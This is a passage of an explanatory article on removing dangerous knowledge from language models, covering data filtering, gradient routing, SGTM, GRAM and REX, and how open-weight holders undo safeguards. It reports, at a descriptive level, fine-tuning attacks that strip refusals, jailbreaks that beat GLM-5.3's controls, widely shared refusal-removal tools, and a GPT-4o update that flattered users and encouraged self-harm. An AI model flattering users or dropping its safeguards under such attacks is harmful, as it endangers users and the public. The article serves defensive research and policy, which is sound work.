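Knowledge of neighbouring subjects declines most. For the billion-weight models, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.44 with document filtering, 0.59 with DETER and 1.01 with token removal. On questions from other subjects, it rose by 0.03 to 0.16. A developer who wants a model to help with ordinary biology but not with pathogens would have to accept some of this damage or find a more precise classifier.

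A company that wants to filter a newly discovered capability out of a finished model has to train the model again, which is expensive. Rathi and Radford's result on late filtering suggests that restarting halfway wouldn't save much. The training runs for O'Brien and colleagues' project cost $476,000 in computing, for models far smaller than those that companies now sell.

Putting a subject back is easier for the developer, who still has the missing documents and can continue training on them. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fuller version to people it has vetted. This would suit dual-use knowledge, such as virology that helps both vaccine makers and attackers. The arrangement works best for a company that keeps its weights private.

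Several large developers have said they filter dangerous material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked, so outsiders couldn't compare those models with the ones in these experiments.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

Filtering suits knowledge that is precise and appears in a small part of the training data. A model can't work out the result of a particular virology experiment from general knowledge, and that result will rarely appear elsewhere in the data. A filtered model can still use facts supplied in the prompt.

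The answer is different for tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights that another team had built, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. A grading program scored their replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on compliance and usefulness. Without an attack, the unfiltered model scored 0.16 and the filtered one 0.00. After an attack that fine-tuned them on harmful replies, both scored about 0.55.

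The filtered model was easier to mislead with a prompt. When the prompt contained examples of harmful replies, it scored 0.85, against 0.67 for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that agreeing to a harmful request, or writing abuse, mainly requires a certain style, which a model can copy from a few examples. They caution that these models were small. Some researchers think a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

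Rathi and Radford found no such problem with medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model, refusing medical questions about twice as often without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Its training data contained plenty of ordinary text and almost no medicine, which probably made medical questions easy to recognize. The document-filtered model did poorly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

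This way of recognising a subject is crude. Small models trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered both and then wanted to allow questions about only one would probably have trouble teaching the model the difference.

General skills are probably the hardest to filter. As Triantafillou and colleagues point out, they can come from many kinds of text, and a classifier that looks for a dangerous topic will miss most of that text. Relearning may also be quick, as in the Rust experiment, where the model apparently relied heavily on general programming knowledge. A developer who filtered out examples of software attacks but kept ordinary programming could expect similarly quick relearning.

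Filtering may also eventually become less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it worked better on their larger models, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, which is too few to settle whether this would happen.

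## Can a capability be confined to a part of the model that is then cut out?

Intel could leave the FPU out of later i486SX chips because it was a separate block in the design. A neural network normally has no separate block for biology or Korean, but researchers can train a network to have one. They choose part of the network before training, steer what the model learns about the subject into that part, and delete the part afterwards. In small models, this removal is about as hard to reverse as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it works better than filtering when some of the unwanted text isn't labeled as such.

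Finding and deleting the part of an ordinary model that holds a capability is less promising. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces capabilities to particular attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and reports that deleting those heads damages the capabilities. But its aim was to locate capabilities, and removing one permanently is harder than damaging it. When other researchers pruned the parts of a model that handled a concept, the model relearned it very quickly.

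### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique behind most of this work. In ordinary training, any piece of text can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a number that depends on both the text and the place in the network. In simplified form,

change in weight = −η × m × gradient

where η is the learning rate and m is usually 1 (learn here) or 0 (don't). The model still uses all its weights to predict the next token, so m affects only where it learns.

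In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they updated only those middle-layer weights that feed one of the many numbers passed from layer to layer. After training, raising that number made the model write about California. The number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted learning for those words. They call this effect absorption, meaning that confining what the model learns from a few examples of a subject to one part of the model draws related material into that part too.

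They then tried removing a capability from a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. They added spare neurons, routed the tree stories to those neurons during training, and deleted the neurons at the end. When every tree story had a label, filtering was the hardest method to reverse. When some labels were missing, routing worked better than filtering, even after the model was retrained on 64 tree stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories.

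A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the chosen neurons badly damaged the model, so the researchers repaired it with 32 steps of training on ordinary web text. They then retrained it on two documents about dangerous biology, a very weak attempt to restore what had been removed. Its loss on other such documents stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The difference remained when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

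### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the technique into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Each layer of their models has 32 attention heads and a block of neurons that processes the heads' output. Before training, they reserve one head and 64 neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Their largest model has 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each, so the reserved parts hold about 4 million of its 254 million weights.

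During training, the treatment of each text depends on its label. If the unwanted subject is biology, the rules are:

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole model | Only the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled, possibly with some biology | The whole model | All weights |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Everything except the reserved parts, which count as zero | Only the other weights |

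The last rule trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved parts, so removing them does little harm. When training ends, the researchers set all the reserved weights to zero. This amounts to deleting them, because zeros hold no information.

SGTM blocks changes to the weights, while the original method blocked the error signal on its way back through the network, which also distorted what other weights learned. The original method also let some layers learn from the unwanted text. When Shilov and colleagues tried both methods on the same task, the model trained with the original method finished about where a filtered model was a fifth of the way through training.

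### Why missed labels do less harm

A simplified example shows how absorption could work. Suppose that the right prediction on biology text is 1, that the reserved weights contribute f and that the other weights contribute r. Each unlabelled biology article then changes r by

η × (1 − r − f)

If labelled articles have already raised f to 0.9 and r is still 0, the error is only 0.1. A filtered model has no reserved part, so f is 0 and the error is 1. The same missed article therefore changes the filtered model's permanent weights ten times as much.

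Shilov and colleagues tested this with a model of 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove the Spanish while deliberately leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled. Whatever share they left unlabelled, the SGTM model had less Spanish left than a filtered model, but its English was slightly worse. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was roughly as good as the filtered model's had been four fifths of the way through training.

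They also estimated how much Spanish leaked into the permanent weights. In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These figures may make SGTM look slightly better than it is, because deleting parts of a model can raise its loss without removing knowledge, and the researchers did not correct for this as they did in their main results.

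Another check supports the absorption account. When the researchers gave a trained model unlabeled Spanish text, the reserved weights changed much more, relative to their size, than the others.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic experiment used the 254-million-weight model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

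The middle columns of the table show how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to perform as badly as each model. A high figure is good for biology and bad elsewhere. The last column shows how many tokens of biology text each model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
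| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 6% | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| RMU | Not given | Not given | Not given | 13 million |

The 6 per cent is the penalty for using SGTM, though the paper gives it as 5 per cent in places. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because the computing saved by leaving out biology was used to train them on other articles.

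With the strictly filtered model as the oracle, SGTM has a restoration ratio of 1 and RMU has a ratio of 0.14, so by this test SGTM removed biology knowledge and RMU suppressed it. Recovery took about two thirds as many tokens as all the biology articles contained, but such totals vary greatly between experiments, as the filtering studies on medicine and dangerous biology showed.

The SGTM model had slightly worse general knowledge than either filtered model, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was about as good as the SGTM model's. The SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only shallowly removed.

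A company might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users. With the standard settings, this model was poor at biology even before the deletion. An ordinary model would reach the same loss with 85 per cent less computing. Looser settings cut that figure to 30 per cent but weakened the removal from 99 per cent to 88 per cent.

### One module for each subject

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is an attempt to produce both versions properly. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with the AI company Anthropic. It gives every layer a large core block of neurons and a small extra block for each sensitive subject. The extra blocks for one subject form a module. A layer's output is

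core(x) + t₁ × module₁(x) + t₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each t is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes included so that the core learns to work with or without one.

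Letting the core learn from sensitive text more often makes it better at other text but weakens the removal. Roland and colleagues varied how often this happened in a small model trained on children's stories. They scored each result by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. When the core never learned from the special topics, it scored 0.90 on other stories and 0.69 on topics whose modules were off. When it always learned from them, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.89, so the removal mostly failed.

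With an intermediate setting, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered stories. Topics with the module off scored 0.77, against 0.78 for filtering, and after fine-tuning on 128 stories from each missing topic, the scores rose to 0.86 and 0.87. The same fine-tuning raised maximum entropy unlearning from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery. Given an opening about a strange whirring noise outside a house, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when it had its alien module, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't.

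### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code). The training data contained about 16 billion general tokens and 40 million for each special subject. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. It needed one training run, compared with five for filtering, and its four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations.

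Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each missing subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but fine-tuning reversed most of the maximum entropy unlearning. The researchers call this a test against a limited attacker, and expect that much more data would partly restore the subject even in a filtered model.

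A simpler method did as well in this test. The researchers trained a model on filtered data and then gave it a LoRA add-on for each subject, which they could also delete. But GRAM's modules worked well together, whereas using several add-ons at once made the model worse. GRAM also coped better when half of the training text had no labels. The removed subjects then scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or the add-ons. The researchers had dropped those labels at random, though, and a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as documents that use unusual terms. Roland and colleagues' blog post about the work lists errors of this kind as an open question.

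### Larger models

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap. This is encouraging, but according to the blog post, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

The design of the test also partly explains the fine-tuning result. The attack stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. That was equal to about 22 per cent of the text on each subject in the smallest model's original training data, and about 0.2 per cent in the largest model's. An attack that shrinks a hundredfold relative to the training data would probably look weaker against any model.

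The largest GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined training batches at that size. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the GRAM results as preliminary. The researchers measured loss throughout, not performance on real tasks, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

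### Adding a removable part to a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require starting with an untrained network. Cloud is an author of all three papers on gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM, so the evidence comes from overlapping teams. A separate group at the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to move knowledge into a removable part of already trained models, using a method called REX (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*).

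REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add eight experts to each layer, initially copied from the experts used much more for dangerous text than for ordinary text, and weaken the originals. In further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts, ordinary text changes only the old ones, and the router learns to send dangerous text to the new ones. The researchers then cut out the new experts and use RMU to suppress what remains.

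Cutting out the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, from 83.2 to 62.9 per cent, and the RMU step then lowered it to 32.4 per cent. The first step accounted for less than half of the drop. The MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 over the two steps.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life sciences left out. The best rival method, RMU alone, went from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, while REX rose only to 42.8. But for that result, they put the dangerous experts back before fine-tuning and cut them out again afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but a stranger who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The paper also reports what happens without them:

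| Treatment of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The same RMU step with nothing cut out | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Experts cut out, RMU, then fine-tuning without the experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Experts cut out, RMU, then fine-tuning with the experts back in until the end | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The middle row is the relevant one for an open-weight release. Its final score, 63.0 per cent, almost matches the model's score after the cut and before RMU. Another model, Intern-S2, showed the same pattern, scoring 64.3 per cent after the cut alone and 64.6 after all the steps and fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning reversed the suppression but not the cut. On a third model, Gemma 4, fine-tuning reversed only part of the suppression. None of these runs used biology text, so they show how well the removal survives ordinary use, not an attack.

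### Switching a module off or deleting it

Whether a removal lasts depends on what happens to the module. A company that runs a GRAM model on its own servers can keep virology switched off for most customers by setting one number, t, to 0. It can set t back to 1 for a vetted laboratory, much as Intel's paid unlocks turned on features already in the processor. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised t from 0 to 1, the virology score rose to about 0.98, with no training and no change in general ability.

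Customers who only send prompts can't reach that number, so masking the module protects against them. An employee with access to the complete weights can reach it, as can someone who steals them, so the capability remains intact for both.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a company releasing open weights could delete the module before publishing them. People who download the model could not then restore the capability by changing a number, and would have to train the model on the subject again. How much training that takes depends on how much of the subject leaked into the rest of the model, which is why the comparison with filtering matters.

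If the developer keeps a copy of the deleted part, that copy needs protection. When Jin and colleagues put the removed experts back into the cut and cleaned Qwen3.5, its biology score rose from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. A leak of the experts alone would therefore undo the removal for everyone who had the public model. The leaked file can be small. For example, each module in the 800-million-weight GRAM model has 49 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

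### Knowledge that won't separate

Cutting out a part assumes that the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. They see this as a reason to prefer routing, because a filter might have to remove so much that the model became useless at biology, while routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities. They claim that routing might improve this trade-off, not that it would eliminate it. Roland and colleagues concede that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when the overlap is large, and Anthropic makes the same point about filtering.

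The experiments already show some of this damage. SGTM weakened the Wikipedia model much more in medicine, chemistry and environmental science than in general knowledge. Jin and colleagues found that, in the REX models with biology removed, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in the MMLU score, although they make up only 15 per cent of its questions. Intern-S2 scored 68 per cent on those subjects, compared with 86 per cent after RMU alone.

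A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge or learn it from documents in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share this weakness with filtering, and regard SGTM as one layer of protection among several. A reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually and rederive missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, because working something out from millions of tokens of virology takes more computing than already knowing it, and because a company can monitor what users feed into a model on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor this, so the extra computing would be the only obstacle.

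## What can someone holding model weights do that a chip's owner cannot?

Someone who holds a model's weights can train the model to do something it never could, then give identical copies of the result to anyone. A chip's owner can do neither. Late i486SX chips had no FPU, and their owners couldn't add one to the chip. An owner who somehow revived the disabled FPU on an early i486SX would have improved only that one computer. Chip owners and model users can both use something external to supply a missing capability, though this works differently for a model.

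### Relearning has a price

Even completely removing a capability only determines how much work it takes to put it back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protection against tampering can at most make the work "sufficiently onerous".

The computing needed for an attack can be cheap. The longest attack on the filtered biology models ran for 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental rate of $4 per processor per hour. That attack didn't close the whole gap, but one ten times as long would still cost less than $1,400. Larger models cost more to train, but computing tends to get cheaper over time, and published weights stay the same.

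The holder of the weights also needs material to train the model on. Nobody can teach a model virology without text about virology, and a person who already has good instructions for making a pathogen has less need of a model that can supply them. This obstacle is smaller for skills that a model can practise. The Chinese company Z.ai made its GLM-5.3 model better at finding software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such practice requires tasks and a way to check the results, but not a library of written attacks.

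### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before the AI company OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make versions of the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as good as possible at biology or cybersecurity. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the successful attempts become more likely.

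They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, in a version that didn't refuse either. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average. The cybersecurity version stayed below o3. OpenAI had judged that o3 couldn't give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. (It was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as though it had reached that level.)

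Two of the biology results show the difference between a suppressed ability and a missing one. On a test of written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to reply, but the retrained model beat the human experts. On debugging laboratory protocols, where refusal wasn't the main obstacle, the model fell short of the experts even after training on data made for that purpose, which suggests that even a well-funded attacker may not be able to train a model to do everything.

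The study provides less evidence about filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. But a model can still learn plenty from half the data. The filters in the Deep Ignorance experiment were designed to remove the dangerous material altogether, which may be why they had a clearer effect.

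OpenAI also put extra emphasis on how much gpt-oss added to what was already public, since it couldn't take the model back. It added little. On the SecureBio tests, gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, when both could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the rival models the same hostile training, so the true difference was probably smaller. The weakness of this approach is that each release in a long series could add a little and still pass. Later training methods might also get more out of the same weights.

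### Assessments in 2026

Open-weight models have become much more capable since then, and some of the main public assessments do not go as far as OpenAI did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, published in June, matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. CAISI ran the model on its own servers but left its refusals in place, so it warned that its safeguard results were a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Even with these safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software, though it did refuse most of 30 openly malicious requests.

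*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar estimate. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

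Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past these controls between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, the model built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, managed 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

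Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 highly. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 more or less as published, not after a million dollars of hostile training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. OpenAI's figures, too, are only the most that one team achieved with the methods it had.

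High test scores also don't establish how much harm follows. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the writer Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and because nobody can monitor private copies, investigators might not be able to trace an attack to the model.

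### One altered copy can serve everyone

Owners of AMD's Phenom II could share instructions for unlocking a core, but each owner had to try them on their own chip, with mixed results. Someone holding model weights needs to alter them only once, and every copy of the altered model works equally well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards. The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai produced the framework jointly.

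Model weights can be copied, so only one group has to pay for relearning a removed capability. Vonk reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost Anthropic about $1,200. If 10,000 people downloaded the result, that would come to 12 cents each. Even a defence that is too expensive for nearly everyone to break fails once one well-funded group breaks it and publishes the weights. Developers should therefore compare a model's tamper resistance with the budget of the best-equipped group likely to share the result, rather than a typical user's budget.

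Altered models are already common. In May, the American radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but that count covers several labels for models without safeguards, so the two figures don't measure growth between May and July. Both figures count uploads, some of which may be versions of the same model.

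Downloads give a better idea of use. According to the law firm Akerman, the creator of one removal tool claimed that people had used it to make over 3,500 altered versions, with 13 million downloads in total. That is an average of about 3,700 each, though one person or automated system can download a file many times. The unaltered gpt-oss-120b alone has more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

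These figures mostly concern models that had been trained to refuse, so they show how widely models can spread once someone has reversed that suppression. They don't measure how often people teach a model a subject that its developer filtered out. In many of these models, the suppression seems to be thoroughly gone. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the altered models in a counter-terrorism benchmark had almost no guardrails.

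Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests wasn't necessarily designed for either. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from offering the result to everyone. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. The same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site in November. Removing a model from the site also doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

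Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing and expertise. But a group that can afford the hardware can sell access to others, who then don't need the weights or the machines to run them. Gizmodo reported in September that a start-up in Palo Alto was offering a model built on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards.

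### Supplying the knowledge from outside

The owner of an i486SX could plug in a 487SX or run an emulator. Similarly, a model's user can put documents about the removed subject in the prompt or let the model search for them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Each model answered them twice, once without the abstract (closed book) and once with it (open book).

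The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could use facts in the prompt that they hadn't learned in training. Models that had also been through circuit breaking mostly failed, even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking apparently also disrupts a model's use of text that the user supplies, so it complements filtering, which leaves little knowledge to recover.

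None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents, probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and nothing then stopped the model from reading the abstract. Harmless text can also undo circuit breaking, so an attacker might not need dangerous text for the fine-tuning.

The open-book test was designed to be easy. Finding an answer in an abstract is much simpler than planning an experiment from fifty papers, and the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could do the harder task. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can search for such documents could read them without the model's help. The model would help more if the documents were long and technical. OpenAI evidently thought outside information was useful, since it trained the biology version of gpt-oss to use a web browser after finding that browsing substantially raised scores on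 biology risk tests.

The emulator is the closer match of the two hardware remedies because it used the i486SX's working circuits to do a job for which the chip had no dedicated circuit. A filtered model likewise applies its general reading ability to a subject missing from its training data. The 487SX took over the whole machine, so its counterpart would be switching to a different model. But an emulator can reproduce floating-point arithmetic exactly, only more slowly, whereas a model can misinterpret a paper, and no paper contains everything an experienced virologist knows. Circuit breaking has no equivalent on the chip, because Intel couldn't have stopped an i486SX from emulating an FPU without breaking the integer arithmetic that all its other software needed.

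### Which removals matter against whom

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum and puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Fine-tuning services fall just short of that boundary.

| | Ordinary user of a hosted model | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
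| What the person can change | The prompt | The prompt and, within limits, the weights | Everything |
| What the company can still do | Filter, monitor, update or withdraw | The same, and screen the training examples | Nothing to existing copies |
| Refusal training and most unlearning | Useful, especially with filters | May fail after harmless training | Usually cheap to undo |
| Data filtering | Useful, but supplied documents can fill gaps | Survives harmless training | Raises the price of relearning |

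Suppressing a capability can be enough against ordinary users of a hosted model, who can't access the weights. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic was testing its own product. A company that hosts a model can also correct mistakes after release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss, because other people control them.

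The open-book weakness can be useful on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive biology out of a model's training data, then connect the model to a database of that material for trusted users only. The company could then grant or withdraw access without retraining the model. It would still need to watch for other users pasting in similar documents.

A company that sells fine-tuning needs removals that survive training on innocent data. In the biology experiment, filtering achieved this but circuit breaking didn't. Screening customers' training examples helps but isn't reliable. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have tampered with models through commercial fine-tuning services. The company could also test each customer's altered model for the unwanted capability before making the model available, which the publisher of an open-weight model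 has no opportunity to do.

Someone who holds open weights can disable the model's filters, train the model further for as long as money allows, and give it documents on the removed subject. Only filtering the training data, and perhaps deleting a module that held the subject, is likely to delay them much. Tse and colleagues argue that, because the publisher can't step in later, an open-weight model should trigger extra precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability than a closed one.

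People can move between these groups. Someone who uses GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's website is an ordinary user until they download the weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything the holder of an open-weight model can, so a company that relies on suppression also relies on keeping the weights secret.
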